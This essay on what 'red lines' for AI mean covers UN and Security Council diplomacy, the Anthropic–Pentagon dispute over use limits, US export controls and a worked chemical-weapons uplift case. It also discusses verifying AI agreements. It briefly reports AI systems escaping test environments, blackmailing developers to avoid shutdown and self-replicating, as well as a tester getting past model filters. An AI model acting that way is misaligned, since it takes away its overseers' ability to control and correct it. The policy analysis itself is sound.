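China has taken the opposite position on institutions but has said little about what they should prohibit. At the 2025 debate Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, asked countries to make the UN "the main channel" for governing AI. He also said they must keep to "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability", according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He did not define "peaceful" or "controllability", so nobody could tell whether a given model had crossed that line. China is also building an institution of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which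 will probably have its headquarters there.

The UN's main forum on the subject is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the UN launched it on 25 September 2025, the day after the American rejection. All 193 member states could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union warned against a race to the bottom.

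Before the Geneva session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups put safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping poorer countries acquire computing power and skills. Tanner and colleagues also report that some participants in a later discussion found the Geneva talks abstract. The next session is in New York in May 2027, five months after the Global Call's deadline, and the dialogue currently has no mandate to meet after that.

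The clearest official support for red lines came from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is "too powerful". Both examples are behaviours, so a regulator would often learn of a violation only afterwards. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, points out that both had precedents, in the Hugging Face break-in and in companies' published evaluations.

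Türk called on the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines" with independent verification, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. This group is much smaller than the UN's membership, and more powerful. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so a few governments besides the US and China could slow development if they chose. Türk can only ask, and a week after his appeal he sent a letter urging states and developers to act, as AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported.

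### The 2026 General Assembly and Bridgetown

AI had by then become a routine subject for heads of government. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports a later UN count of 135 leaders.

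That month's Security Council meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council can bind every UN member. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution, and they disagreed about who should set the rules. The table draws partly on the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

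| Government | What its representative wanted | Who would set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No pause, and no "drift toward global governance" | National governments |
| China | Solidarity, with equal weight on development and security | States, with the UN as the main channel |
| Russia | Human control over what AI does | Each state at home, with consensus talks between governments |
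| France | Common rules, stronger oversight and a global mechanism | States, within the UN |
| Britain | Safe AI, transparent companies and better protection against accidents | Governments, through regulation |

The company heads were more specific than most of the governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted verification systems, so that states could check each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Altman asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do, and Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Executives who ask for rules may expect to influence them, and may know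 that the American government will refuse, but they have made it harder for governments to argue that the industry would never accept limits.

Two months later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). None of these is a prohibition, although states could add some. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

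The Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's text, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Participants also wanted an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The emphasis on capacity is understandable, because a country with no advanced AI gains some safety from a ban but may suspect that the ban will preserve other countries' lead, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

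The Global Call's deadline for an agreement is the end of 2026, less than four weeks away, and no agreement is in sight. States have not launched negotiations on red lines either, which was the organisers' smaller aim. The most progress has been on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's ten examples. Governments in Geneva have agreed to draft rules on them, which may or may not be binding. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which could be useful in a crisis but does not prohibit anything.

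### Two use limits in a Pentagon contract

While diplomats discussed prohibitions that might take years, Anthropic was already trying to hold its own government to two limits. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, but the two sides then disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)).

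Anthropic and the department disagreed about who should decide the limits, though both denied that any real operation was at stake. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the limits had not affected a single government mission, and the department's spokesman said the department had no interest in doing either of the things they prohibited.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital for national defence but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them. On surveillance, he complained that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine such records into a picture of almost anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would still have allowed much of what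 Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. After it passed, Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. The designation went further than cancelling the contract because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

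The government had a serious case. Voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress decides what the armed forces may lawfully do, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an officer might have to ask a software company for permission during an operation, and the answer could change whenever the company changed its leaders or its views. The problem is worse for AI than for aircraft or shells, because a supplier can train a model to refuse. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this point in the federal appeals court in Washington. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

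This argument gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a weaker reason to restrict what other companies may use. Anthropic also did not claim to govern the armed forces. A company that declines to sell a product for some purpose leaves the government free to find another supplier, and the government did so within hours.

That supplier was OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with the department on the night the deadline expired. Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he said the new contract reflected them. But the contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied on existing law, technical safeguards and the involvement of OpenAI staff to keep the department within those limits. A few days later, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said publicly that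 Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI thus endorsed the limits but accepted the principle the department had fought for, that the law should set them.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same demands. More than thirty from OpenAI and Google DeepMind later supported Anthropic in court, and the head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned over her company's deal. A joint position made sense because a contractual use limit has little force if a competitor will sign without it. Their employers did not adopt one.

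Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, calling the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" and finding that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Neither ruling decides whether the government should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

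The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The administration has also made its position a general rule through a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. The memorandum also directs the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A company can still write a use limit into a federal contract, but it now risks losing the business. The Pentagon can revise its own policy at any time.

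### Controls without a declared line

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Anthropic dispute was part of a wider change in which American security agencies took a more active role in overseeing AI suppliers and setting limits on how AI is used. The events of June 2026 are the best evidence for this.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order and the memorandum that followed as a turn towards a more custodial approach. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what technology may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became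 available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department used its existing powers to take two finished models off the market at once, without a treaty or a new law. No company threshold has ever led to a finished model being taken off the market, and scientists who declare a red line have no power to force a withdrawal.

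But a company can design a model to stay below a limit only if it knows where the limit is. The process for deciding which models the June order covers is classified, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats similar models alike. This matters particularly for Anthropic, which was fighting the same government in court when it had to withdraw its models. A published standard would have helped the Commerce Department show that it was responding to a danger rather than to a critic. A detailed list of dangerous abilities could guide an attacker, which partly justifies secrecy, but a government can publish a general standard and keep the test questions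 to itself.

In September the administration took a much gentler approach. On the 29th Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to have strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the steps are voluntary and that some companies had already taken or promised some of them.

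The accord's terms are procedures. They set no capability limit and forbid no specific act. An auditor could find that a company's controls worked perfectly and still have no standard for judging whether its model was too dangerous to release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump, who had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it.

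Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" so soon after the hacking incidents. The accord's defenders could answer that outside audits are new for some of the companies, and that the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. An auditor's warning now goes to a committee of the company's own board, but it could have legal consequences if Congress codified the steps.

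### What would settle who decides

A statute could resolve much of the Pentagon dispute. The department asked to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, so if Congress banned the purchase of bulk data for domestic surveillance, or required a human decision before an AI-controlled weapon fires, those uses would be unlawful. Anthropic would no longer need its own limits on them, and the department could not object that a private company had imposed the limits. Congress could also write the June controls into law, defining which models need approval, who gives it and how a developer can appeal. Such a law would still not apply to foreign developers unless they sold in the United States.

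A treaty would be necessary wherever one country's restraint is worthless without another's. Amodei's suggested ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is a sensible place to begin, because nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons and Trump has spoken of enforcing the existing ban. Since those states have already made that promise, another promise alone would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A new agreement could usefully require states to test the models built on their territory and show the results to the other states.

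Both a law and a treaty would therefore depend on a body with the right to inspect. METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic agreed. The US government's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the June order gave the leading roles to other agencies. An inspector with legal powers could demand records a company would rather withhold, including tests it chose not to publish. Companies would then lose their best argument for deciding alone, because someone else would know their systems nearly as well. Scientists could design the tests and judge the results, and an elected government could decide what to do about them. The OPCW divided the work similarly over Syria, when its investigators identified the attackers and its members voted on the penalty.

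An international inspectorate is unlikely while the United States rejects central control and Russia wants each state to set its own limits. National inspectors would not conflict with either position, and governments could begin by comparing their methods and findings, as the scientists proposed in Venice. Each government would still have to trust the reports of a rival's inspectors. On the day of the White House accord, Trump showed little interest in even this limited cooperation. Asked about working with China, he said, "Why would I want to do anything?", and gave as his reason that the United States was ahead.

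## How the meanings get confused, with one case judged by each

People who disagree about who should draw red lines for AI may also mean different things by "red line". Judging one case by each kind of line makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release. Volunteers with basic scientific training try to plan how to make a known chemical weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet. The first group does far better, and the developer concludes that the model would substantially help novices. Nobody outside the company has used the model, and nobody has made a weapon.

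On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of a similar risk, that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. The case assumes unusually good evidence, though. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an anonymous blog post by osint4cbrne, the existing chemical benchmarks all test whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses dangerous chemistry. None of them measures how much better a person would do with the model's help.

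### A capability that nobody has used

The model has probably crossed two company thresholds, OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons. A developer with either policy would have to protect the model better against misuse and theft. It could then release the model, and would break its promise only if it went ahead without those safeguards.

Such a system should not exist under the IDAIS Beijing statement, which says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The statement makes no exception for a system with good safeguards or for one that never leaves the laboratory.

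The developer might reply that a novice who makes a known weapon is not designing one, which fits the wording but is surely not what the signatories meant. A better reply is that the line applies to a whole system, including its filters, and that a system that reliably refuses to help does not increase anyone's ability. On this reading the scientists' line, which nobody is obliged to act on under either reading, comes close to a company threshold with a much higher standard of proof. Anthropic's May 2025 filters would not have met that standard, because a tester soon got past them.

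The answer is different again under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it binds states and concerns weapons. A model is neither a toxic chemical nor a device for delivering one, and the developer is a private company that has made no weapon. The Convention also forbids states to help anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, but a government that lets a company test a general-purpose model is hardly helping a weapons programme that doesn't exist. The government's position would be much weaker if it knew that a particular customer was making a chemical weapon and let the company keep supplying the model.

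Each member must also apply the ban through its own criminal law. An ordinary law against making chemical weapons meets that duty, and it applies whether the offender learned the method from a model or a textbook. The Convention does not require a law against a model's abilities, so a government that learned of the test result would have good reason to act but would not breach the Convention by failing to.

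The model does not fall under any of the practices banned by the European Union's AI Act, but Schwab and colleagues note that the Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that developers can be fined if they don't. The Act's duty to report serious incidents would not yet apply, because nobody has been hurt.

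The case would not trigger a state threat like Obama's, which concerned weapons "moving around or being utilized", because the case involves no weapons. The test result would matter if a government drew its line at a capability instead, as Netanyahu did with Iran's uranium. No customer has broken a contractual use limit, because the model has no customers.

### The same case after someone makes the weapon

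In a variation of this case, the developer has added its safeguards and released the model. A user gets past the safeguards and makes the weapon with the model's help, but has not yet harmed anyone.

The company threshold concerned the model's ability, so somebody using the model to build a chemical weapon does not cross it again. This use does show that the safeguards failed at least once. But the company promised that its safeguards would meet a certain standard, not that nobody would ever get past them, so it could still have kept its promise in full. A critic would have to show that the safeguards fell short of that standard.

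The event alone is also limited evidence of how much the model helps novices. If the maker was a trained chemist, investigators would learn little about this. If the maker was a novice, they would still have to work out how much of the help came from the model rather than other sources.

Little has changed for the Beijing signatories, because on a plain reading of their statement the model should never have existed. The only difference is that it is now harder to deny that the model's help was substantial.

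The legal position changes most. The maker has committed a serious crime in any country that has passed the required law. If the maker works for a government laboratory, that state has broken the Convention even if it never uses the weapon. The state where the developer is based has broken it only if it knowingly helped or had failed to pass the required law. The developer's liability depends on national law, and probably on what its staff knew.

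A threat with Obama's original wording doesn't apply here, because it covered moving or using weapons, not making them. He also wasn't trying to deter a lone criminal in a third country.

| Kind of line | The model could help, but nobody has used it | A user makes the weapon with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | Crossed; release may follow once safeguards are in place | No new crossing; the safeguards failed, perhaps without any broken promise |
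| Scientists' line (Beijing) | Crossed, on the plain reading | Still crossed |
| State prohibition (Chemical Weapons Convention) | No breach, if the state has the required criminal law | A crime by the maker; a breach by a state only if it made the weapon, helped, or failed to legislate |
| State threat (Obama's wording) | Not crossed | Not crossed until someone moves or uses the weapon |
| Contractual use limit | Not broken | Broken by the user, who loses access |

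Before anyone makes the weapon, two reporters who agree on every fact could both be right when one writes that an AI model has crossed a red line on chemical weapons and the other writes that nobody has.

### Confusions in published texts

Campaigners, researchers and officials often confuse these meanings. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as absolute prohibitions, then says that company frameworks have begun to implement them. Its example is OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model at its Critical level of hacking ability. But that promise is conditional, and OpenAI put a model at that level on sale in September 2026. The organisers also say that companies' definitions need to be harmonised and strengthened, so they may regard the frameworks as a starting point. A reader could still conclude that OpenAI had accepted a ban.

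The same page lists "red lines on AI" that "already exist", but the items have little in common. The European Union's bans belong on the list. The Seoul commitments are conditional, so they are not absolute prohibitions. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI binds the states that join it, but requires them only to consider whether some uses need a ban. The list also includes America's AI Action Plan because it calls for an "evaluation ecosystem", which might help someone set a threshold but is not itself a limit.

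Non-binding texts often gain authority when others cite them, as the organisers cite UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains, records the IDAIS statement as "Enacted" on 11 March 2024 and as applying mainly to government. The database probably has only a few status labels, none of which suits a statement by scientists. But someone searching it for AI rules in force could easily mistake the five Beijing lines for law.

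Another mistake is to report a test score as if it were an event. The Fudan researchers did this when they announced that AI had crossed the self-replication line. Similarly, the Global Call's organisers write that leading companies place their newest models between medium and high on a "risk spectrum" for biological misuse. But OpenAI's High rating describes capability, so it gives little indication of how dangerous a model is once its safeguards are in place.

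People can also mistake warning signs for limits. The Global Call's organisers suggest that red lines could be developed from the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a working group with 15 members from 14 states. The group recommended listing signs of AI misuse so that national authorities would recognise it. Its examples include unusual patterns of queries to chemistry software, anonymous access for sensitive queries, and acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. The group wanted the list to cover mistakes and ignorance as well as malice.

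These signs concern what people do, and officials can use them to decide when to look more closely. The group came closest to a capability threshold when it mentioned "red-flag" tests that makers of AI chemistry tools might run before release, an idea it took from work on biology. None of its 16 recommendations forbids a capability or sets a level at which anything must stop. The list could still help people draft a prohibition, but they would have to decide for themselves what to prohibit.

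Governments make such mistakes too, as Obama did when he said that the world had set his red line.

### What national rules forbid

Most national rules forbid uses of AI, although the debate about red lines is largely about capabilities. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of the system's design or intended use.

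In the chemical case, a ban on the capability would apply before anyone had made a weapon. A ban on the use would apply to the user who made one, and a ban on the outcome would apply only after people had been hurt.

Only one of the 127 prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none takes effect at a specified level of capability. So in nearly all of these places, the developer's test result would not cross any line in the AI rules.

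Nearly all the countries in the study belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and must already punish anyone who makes a chemical weapon, whatever tools that person used. The study counts rules aimed at general-purpose AI and leaves out defence and national security law. Its count therefore shows that governments have barely begun to regulate the capability itself, not that people in those countries may use AI to make chemical weapons.

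The few bans on capabilities are also weak. About a fifth of the 24 are in binding law, compared with about half of the bans on uses. Ten come from the United Arab Emirates, whose AI rules are mostly worded with "should" or "should not".

Rules about the same danger, such as loss of control, can draw different lines. The Emirates' ethics texts say that AI should not hurt or deceive people on its own initiative. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a switch to stop the system at once. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. No two of these rules share a threshold, so a diplomat who counted them as four governments backing the same red line would be mistaken.

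The campaign's six areas of agreement do not match existing law very well either, covering only 43 per cent of the prohibitions in the study. Eight of the EU AI Act's bans fall outside them, including those on scraping facial images and on live facial recognition, although the campaign does name mass surveillance among its ten examples. The binding bans it cites as evidence of progress mostly address dangers other than those its workshops prioritised.

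Someone also has to notice a breach. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the 127 prohibitions they studied include no way to detect one. Of the rest, only 14 per cent, or about eight prohibitions, name a monitor other than the party they regulate. Absolute bans are the closest to the red lines proposed in the Global Call, yet 27 of the 39 include no way to detect a violation. They tend to appear in criminal statutes, which leave detection to complaints and ordinary police work, or in ethics charters, which rely on reputation.

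Testing has the same weakness. The study found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it, and 90 of them let an organisation assess itself. Only two mention uplift trials of the kind imagined in the chemical case, one in the EU's code and the other in a description of the British institute's methods. Outside the EU, no evaluation body in the sample has the power to act on what it finds.

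### What outsiders can check

The score alone is not enough to check a developer's test result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three difficulties for a government that wants to evaluate another country's model. The government must be sure it has the right model, both sides must protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure.

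Technology may help with the first two. Some AI chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, without seeing its weights. Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government, though. Scher and Thiergart also regard the science of evaluation as still in its early stages, so even with secure chips, inspectors might confirm a model's score and still not know how dangerous the model was.

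Inspectors would also have to look for models that a developer had not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent sources of evidence about large-scale computing:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
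- national intelligence agencies

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three could be more precise, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and suggest verifying only the largest uses of computing.

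One way to rule out a secret training run is to account for computing time. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and a forbidden training run would need 2 million. If inspectors can account for more than 8 million chip-hours, too little remains for the forbidden run. This method fails if several sites can work together. Five data centres that each left half a million chip-hours unexplained would pass separately but have 2.5 million between them, enough for the forbidden run.

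These methods suit a rule about training large models much better than a rule about helping to make weapons. They cover activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, but asking a model about chemical weapons takes hardly any computing power. If the developer has published the model's weights, the conversation may take place on a private computer that no inspector will see. Baker and colleagues add that complying with a technical rule does not guarantee the result governments wanted. Every developer's models might score below an agreed limit on a test that missed the real danger.

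Intent is even harder to establish. Computing records can show that a training run took place, and a test can show what a model can do, but neither reveals why a customer asked a question. Inspectors of chemical plants can infer purpose from the amounts in storage, but a conversation leaves no comparable evidence. The OPCW working group also expects that signs of misuse may increasingly appear in how people use software, so monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss some of them.

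The group's list of warning signs is meant for inferring intent from conduct, but it can only work so well because the crime is so rare. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 100 of them want to make a weapon. If a warning sign flagged 90 of those 100 and one in a thousand of the other users, it would flag about 100,000 innocent people, and only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be dangerous. Investigators could use such a sign to decide where to start, but not to prove that anyone had crossed a line.

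| Kind of line | What outsiders could check | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | The test score and the strength of the safeguards, if the company gives access | Whether the test captures the danger |
| Scientists' line | The same, for every model they know about | Whether a hidden model exists |
| State prohibition | Stocks, sites and national laws; large training runs, if a treaty limited them | The purpose behind activities that also have peaceful uses |
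| State threat | Whether the act took place | Who did it, and whether the threat will be carried out |
| Contractual use limit | Records of use, where the customer shares them | What the customer does on closed systems |

### Whether to keep the shared word

The vagueness of "red line" has helped the campaign unite people who fear different things. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that its organisers have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. The organisers would probably have reached fewer with an appeal for capability thresholds, use prohibitions and outcome liability. The phrase also makes it embarrassing for a company to ignore a limit it has publicly called a red line.

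In diplomacy, "red line" suggests that someone will respond if it is crossed, but in most AI cases nobody has agreed to respond. People who hear that a model has crossed a red line, and then see it go on sale a few weeks later, may reasonably conclude that red lines mean nothing. They could then be slower to react when someone breaks a real prohibition. A company may also get credit for accepting a ban when it has promised only to add safeguards. Taking a crossing too seriously could be more dangerous, if one government read a rival's test result as a deliberate provocation.

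Although the ambiguity is useful, especially while campaigners are gathering support, it does the most harm once people rely on a line to protect them. Companies have already reached their own thresholds and governments are being asked to write binding rules, so the harm now seems greater than the benefit. Writers can still use the phrase if they specify which kind of line they mean, such as "OpenAI's own threshold" or "a ban that scientists have proposed", though this is slightly longer and less dramatic.

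Readers can protect themselves by asking five questions of any claim about a red line:

1. Who drew the line, and have the people or governments it should restrain accepted it?
2. Does it concern what a system can do, what the system does, how people use it, or the harm that results?
3. What has actually happened: a test result, an act, or the publication of a statement?
4. Who decided that this was a crossing, and can anyone else check?
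5. What has someone with the power to act promised to do, and on what conditions?

The headline "AI crosses chemical weapons red line" was written about the model before anyone had misused it. The developer set the line for itself, and the line concerns what the model is able to do. The developer judged from a trial with volunteers that the model had crossed it, and outsiders can check that judgement only if the developer gives them access to the model. The developer has promised to strengthen its safeguards, after which it may sell the model. A more accurate headline would be "Developer finds its model could help novices make a chemical weapon, and plans to release it with stronger safeguards".
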